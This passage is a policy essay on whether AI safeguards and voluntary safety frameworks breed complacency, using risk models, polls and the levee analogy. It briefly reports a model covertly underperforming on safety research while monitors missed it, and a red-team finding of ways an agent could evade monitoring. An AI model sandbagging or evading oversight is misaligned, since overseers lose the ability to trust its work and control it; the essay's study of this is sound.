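Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a similar case. Williams and colleagues report that the company used its stricter "ASL-3" protections before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. The protections seem to have let Anthropic release the model without settling that question first. This could have been the careful choice, since Anthropic might otherwise have released the model with weaker protections.

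Whether a safeguard raises or lowers the risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if released without protection, and a safeguard reduces this to 0.2%. The safeguard removes nine-tenths of the risk if the company would have released the model anyway, but raises the risk from zero to 0.2% if it leads the company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. On average, the safeguard lowers the risk as long as there was more than a 10% chance of an unprotected release.

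Given commercial pressure, many models plausibly have a more than 10% chance of being released even without a safeguard, but this may not be true of the most dangerous ones. Companies could provide better evidence by recording, before they develop a safeguard, which models they would release without it and when. An outside auditor could then compare those plans with what the companies did once they had the safeguard.

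### Limits that rise with safety

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as people's own abilities and confidence in safety grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and that shared rules would let each company know what the others had to do.

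Such limits would allow risk compensation but control its extent. Suppose the companies agree to keep the risk of catastrophe at or below 5%. In Trammell's model, with safety work S = 2, a developer without this limit would choose capability C = 1 and accept a risk of 39%. The limit restricts C to about 0.10. If safety work then doubles, the risk at that capability falls to about 2.5%, and the developer can double its capability before the risk returns to 5%.

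Greater capability then offsets 100% of that later improvement, as if the rule had given the companies the fixed target level of risk that Wilde thought people have. The world is still much safer than it would be without the limit. Later safety improvements would reduce the risk further only if the companies let capability rise more slowly than safety. If they raised C by only 50% when safety work doubled, the risk would fall from 5% to about 3.8%.

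The 5% rule works only if companies measure safety correctly. If they believe that S has doubled when it has not changed, the rule lets the risk rise to almost 10%. OpenAI's proposal did not specify the limits or what a company would have to show to pass the first check, on how well people can monitor a model.

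## Whether visible AI safeguards reassure the public and regulators too much

Better safeguards might lead voters and officials to relax, as residents behind a levee sometimes do, even if AI developers don't. Stated in full, this worry has five steps:

1. Safeguards stop the frequent, small harms, such as a chatbot helping with petty fraud.
2. People outside the companies judge how dangerous AI is by the harm they see, so it seems safer to them than it is.
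3. Published safety frameworks suggest that the companies have the remaining danger in hand.
4. Voters press less for binding rules, and governments write fewer rules and prepare less for an emergency.
5. A rare, large failure then does more damage, because there are fewer rules and plans to limit it.

Safeguards clearly stop some everyday harms. Anthropic's command classifier, for instance, caught 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. There is good evidence that people judge flood risk by the floods they have seen, but this fits AI less well, since many people fear an AI catastrophe even though none has happened. In other fields, researchers have tested whether voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws, and whether a few warnings make everything else look safe. Nobody can yet measure how much damage poor preparation would add to an AI catastrophe.

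Even if people do relax, a safeguard can still be worth having. Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 60% and has a 50% chance of passing. On average, the risk is then 70% of what it would be without any prospect of a law. Companies now adopt a voluntary safeguard that cuts the risk by 20%, and the public relaxes enough to lower the law's chance to 40%:

0.8 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61, or 61%

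A visible AI safeguard can weaken support for regulation and still reduce the overall risk. For example, imagine that a safeguard cuts the risk of harm by 20%, and that a proposed law with a 50% chance of passing would cut the remaining risk by 60%. Without the safeguard, the expected risk is 70% of what it would be with neither measure. If the safeguard reassures people and the law's chance falls to 40%, the expected risk is about 61%. It would have been 56% if nobody had relaxed, so complacency cancels about a third of the safeguard's benefit. The safeguard does net harm only if it pushes the law's chance below about 21%. But a safeguard that cuts the risk by just 5% does net harm once the law's chance drops below about 44%. The worry is therefore most serious for measures that look impressive and achieve little.

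### Voluntary rules and the demand for law

The best evidence that voluntary measures weaken support for regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter regulation, most strongly when every company in an industry took part. The result for officials is especially important because they write the rules.

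This can be reasonable. Kolcava (2022) explains in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that the more companies seem to be doing already, the less people expect a new law to add and the more they expect further steps to cost. If an industry really has cut its pollution by 80%, a law has less left to achieve. People are mistaken only if they overestimate what the companies have done, as in the lulling effect.

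A company's promise can also alert people to a problem rather than reassure them. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested both possibilities in two studies and found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring the same changes, though the effect depended on people's politics. This could easily happen with AI. When a company publishes its plan for keeping a chatbot from helping to make biological weapons, many readers learn for the first time that a chatbot might be able to help.

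If voluntary promises do reduce the demand for law, exposing them as hollow may not restore it. Kolcava showed 2,112 Swiss adults a text about plastic packaging or car emissions. Some read a neutral text, some read about the industry's voluntary efforts, and some read about those efforts followed by an accusation that the companies were exaggerating them (greenwashing). The accusation lowered people's faith in the voluntary efforts but only modestly changed their views on regulation, possibly because Swiss voters had already heard a lot about plastic waste and made up their minds.

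No experiment appears to have tested how AI companies' commitments affect support for AI laws. The closest evidence comes from surveys. Using 2023 American data, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support strong regulation. The link was no longer significant once the analysis included how risky people thought AI was. Trust may make AI seem less dangerous and so reduce support for regulation. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who already think AI is safe have less reason to distrust the companies that make it.

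*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation after accounting for how risky people thought AI was. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly inexpensive experiment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a design they could adapt. Participants imagined working at a company whose AI had feelings. Some learned that there were safeguards against painful experiences for the AI, some learned that there were none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. Everyone then said how much they supported the project. A new version could describe safeguards that protect people, then ask participants how much danger they think remains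 and whether they support binding rules. It should include officials as well as voters.

### What a missing warning suggests

A safeguard that covers only some dangers can make the others look smaller. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found something similar with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one experiment, they asked 1,568 social media users which of 32 headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines.

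People would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines when none were labeled. When some were labeled, this fell to 16.1% for the labeled headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unlabeled ones. The overall figure for false headlines fell to about 21%, compared with about 19.5% if the labels had not affected the unlabeled headlines, so that effect offset about 16% of the potential reduction.

This was a reasonable inference for people to make. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. If half of all headlines are true and the checkers make no mistakes, a headline without a stamp has an 80% chance of being true:

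0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

But the inference makes people more likely to share the false headlines that the checkers missed. If checkers had stamped fewer than about a third of the false headlines, and the effect on the rest had been just as large, the labels would have increased the sharing of false headlines overall. In practice the effect would probably shrink, because people have less reason to trust an unstamped headline when few headlines have been checked.

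In an earlier experiment with 5,271 people and a less noticeable warning, the effect on belief was tiny. The average accuracy rating of unlabelled false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the participants asked about this, 21.5% thought the unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified.

When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, people could see that an unstamped headline had not been checked, and the extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared. An AI company could do something similar by listing the dangers it has tested for and those it has not. But judging headlines is very different from judging an AI company, so we can't use the 16% figure to estimate the size of the effect for AI.

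### What companies promise in their frameworks

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for nine elements in the published safety frameworks of 12 companies.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
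| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine subjects in METR's comparison. Cohere's includes four. A tick in the comparison shows only that a company addresses a subject, not how firmly it commits to anything. xAI, for example, describes measures that it "may utilize".

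The companies also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's list includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A reader who sees Meta's careful treatment of biological weapons might assume the company had looked at the other dangers and found them minor, much as people assumed headlines without a stamp were true.

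The frameworks leave the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, largely open. Anthropic's aims to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's requires risks to be "sufficiently minimized", but neither phrase gives a number. Most of the frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. These thresholds are useful for deciding when to add protection, but outsiders can't use them to judge how likely a disaster is once the protection is in place.

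Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare AI practice with established risk management. In the established process, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers might, for example, set the goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The organisation then identifies and analyses the risks and reduces them to an acceptable level. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that some newer safety practices may undermine the established process.

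Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems into those on which scientists disagree, those in which AI practice conflicts with established methods, and those in which people agree on what to do but don't do it properly. More research might help with the scientific disagreements, but a company that isn't following an agreed practice could start without it. They also warn readers not to assume that a subject with few listed problems is in good shape, because researchers may not yet understand it well enough to identify its problems.

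*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes voluntary commitments more harshly. The companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results, and they can change their commitments without anyone else's agreement. The paper also argues that competition weakens the commitments, because a company that lowers its standards puts pressure on the others to follow.

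A published safety framework lets outsiders such as journalists check whether a company released a model too early by its own standards, which they could hardly do without one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise may break the law. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by writing "we will sufficiently minimize the risk" instead of "we will not release a model that fails this test", because the vaguer promise is much harder to break.

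### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing" is the AI version of greenwashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used the word for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score. On many safety tests, more capable models did better.

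A company could train a larger model, see its safety results improve and announce progress, even if nobody had worked on safety. If a model gives true answers to 60% of a set of tricky questions and its successor to 80%, the successor may just know more. It could be as prone to deceiving people as the old model, and more skilled at it.

The improvement may still be real. A model that understands instructions better will probably delete the wrong files less often, which helps users whether the company calls it safety or capability. A correlation between safety and capability scores also doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. But this defence is much stronger for accidents than for misuse or loss of control, which greater capability can make worse. Ren and colleagues found that models' knowledge useful for making weapons tended to grow with general capability.

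The researchers also found that results on some safety tests did not closely follow capability, and they recommend that others in the field concentrate on such tests. A company that wants to show progress on safety could compare two equally capable models, one with the new safeguard and one without.

### Developers who publish bad news

AI companies have published some material that they would have withheld if they wanted only to reassure people. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of how a model worked had proved difficult to achieve. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising, and Anthropic was already using them as a basis for monitoring, but the team said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

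OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Publishing a measure on which its more capable model did worse is close to the opposite of safetywashing.

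Such reports weaken the case that companies are lulling everyone into complacency, but they don't refute it. Few voters read technical reports, and those who do may conclude that such a frank company must have its risks under control, or that a problem it hasn't mentioned doesn't exist. Outsiders also can't tell how many failures a company hasn't disclosed. Regulators would learn more if companies had to report every failure of an agreed kind, because a short list would then be evidence that few had occurred.

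### Public concern has not fallen

Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, though it would be expected to fall if the frameworks had reassured the public. The share of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys with different wording, all of which found more negative than positive views.

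Concern about the worst outcomes seems to have grown. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. By September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats thought the risks were very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

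People don't seem to see the companies' promises as a substitute for law either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. The institute is an advocacy group and made people choose between two options, but its result is consistent with the other polls.

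These polls are fairly strong evidence that safeguards have not already made the public complacent, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so concern might have risen well above 52% if companies had published no frameworks. Like Peltzman's critics, anyone measuring such an effect has to estimate what would have happened without the safeguards.

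People can also worry about AI without putting pressure on politicians. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A politician who ignores AI may therefore lose few votes, even though most voters would like stricter rules. Nothing in the poll suggests that safeguards are the reason voters give AI such low priority. People on floodplains often give little thought to floods even without levees, and voters may care more about immediate concerns such as rent.

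Most of these surveys also leave out regulators. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough. Officials, who meet company staff and read the frameworks, may be more likely than voters to have been reassured too much. But they could also be holding back because they want to stay ahead of China or think early rules would be bad. This is partly why Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with officials is worth repeating for AI.

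### Where the levee comparison fails

AI safeguards resemble levees in several ways. Most people can't inspect a levee or an AI model, so they judge both by what they can see. Levees and AI safeguards can both prevent common failures while leaving a rare one possible. Exposure could also grow, as it does behind levees, if hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI because it has worked well so far.

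Engineers design a levee for a flood of a stated size, and they can use long flood records to estimate how likely a larger one is. AI companies have no similar record of catastrophes from which to estimate their risk. A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 10% a year, three years would still pass without one 73% of the time.

Small AI harms are also a poor guide to large ones. Small and large floods differ mainly in water height, so a levee that works well in one flood is likely to help in others up to its design level. But a filter that stops a chatbot from giving abusive answers provides almost no evidence about whether a more capable model would stay under human control. Unlike floodwater, hackers also search for gaps in the safeguards.

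For these reasons, outsiders have less information than people behind a levee and could misjudge the remaining risk more badly. But complacency is less likely with AI, at least for now. A good levee can keep a town dry for decades, long enough for residents to forget the risk, whereas AI safeguards have failed in public so often that people have had little time to forget they can fail. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported containment failures within weeks of each other.

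Public concern about AI could fall as safeguards improve. If public failures became rare while the chance of a catastrophe stayed much the same, people would be more like residents of a town behind a strong levee. Stable concern in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how people would react after ten years with few public failures. Regularly publishing near misses and test failures could keep people informed during those years without anyone being harmed.

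### The accord as a test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, may show whether voluntary measures replace binding rules or lead to them. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

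The accord resembles the situation in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect, because so much of the industry joined. Amazon and Microsoft, however, are not among the six signatories. Public demand for rules did not obviously collapse in the following days. In a poll published nine days after the signing, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). But many people had probably never heard of the accord, and nine days is too soon to see its effect on legislation.

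Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, only 12 companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had not. Yet those frameworks helped show what a rule might require. California's law now requires large developers to publish them, and the European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. At the federal level, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and again with the accord three years later. These promises may have taken the place of a law, but the government might not have passed one anyway.

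Outside assessors are a better check than a company's own account if they can publish bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

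METR has already shown that such access can produce unwelcome findings. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), it reported several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Readers of the report would be less reassured about the old system but would have good reason to think the new one is better.

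An audit can also mislead people who hear only that a company passed. An auditor who spends three weeks on a company's monitoring may have learned nothing about its protection against biological weapons. Each report should list the systems the auditor did not examine, for the same reason that labelling true headlines helped Pennycook's readers. It should also describe what the company removed, as far as confidentiality allows.

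Over the next year or two, the accord will look like a substitute for law if legislators cite it as a reason to drop bills, or if companies sign weak standards and keep the audits private. It will look more like preparation for law if legislators turn its standards into legal duties and give auditors a right of access that companies can't withdraw. Researchers could ask legislators now which bills they expect to support, and later compare their answers with their votes.

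Incident reporting and emergency planning matter most when safeguards fail. A law that excused companies from these duties because they had signed the accord or passed an audit would repeat the mistake of letting building rules and compulsory insurance lapse behind an accredited levee.
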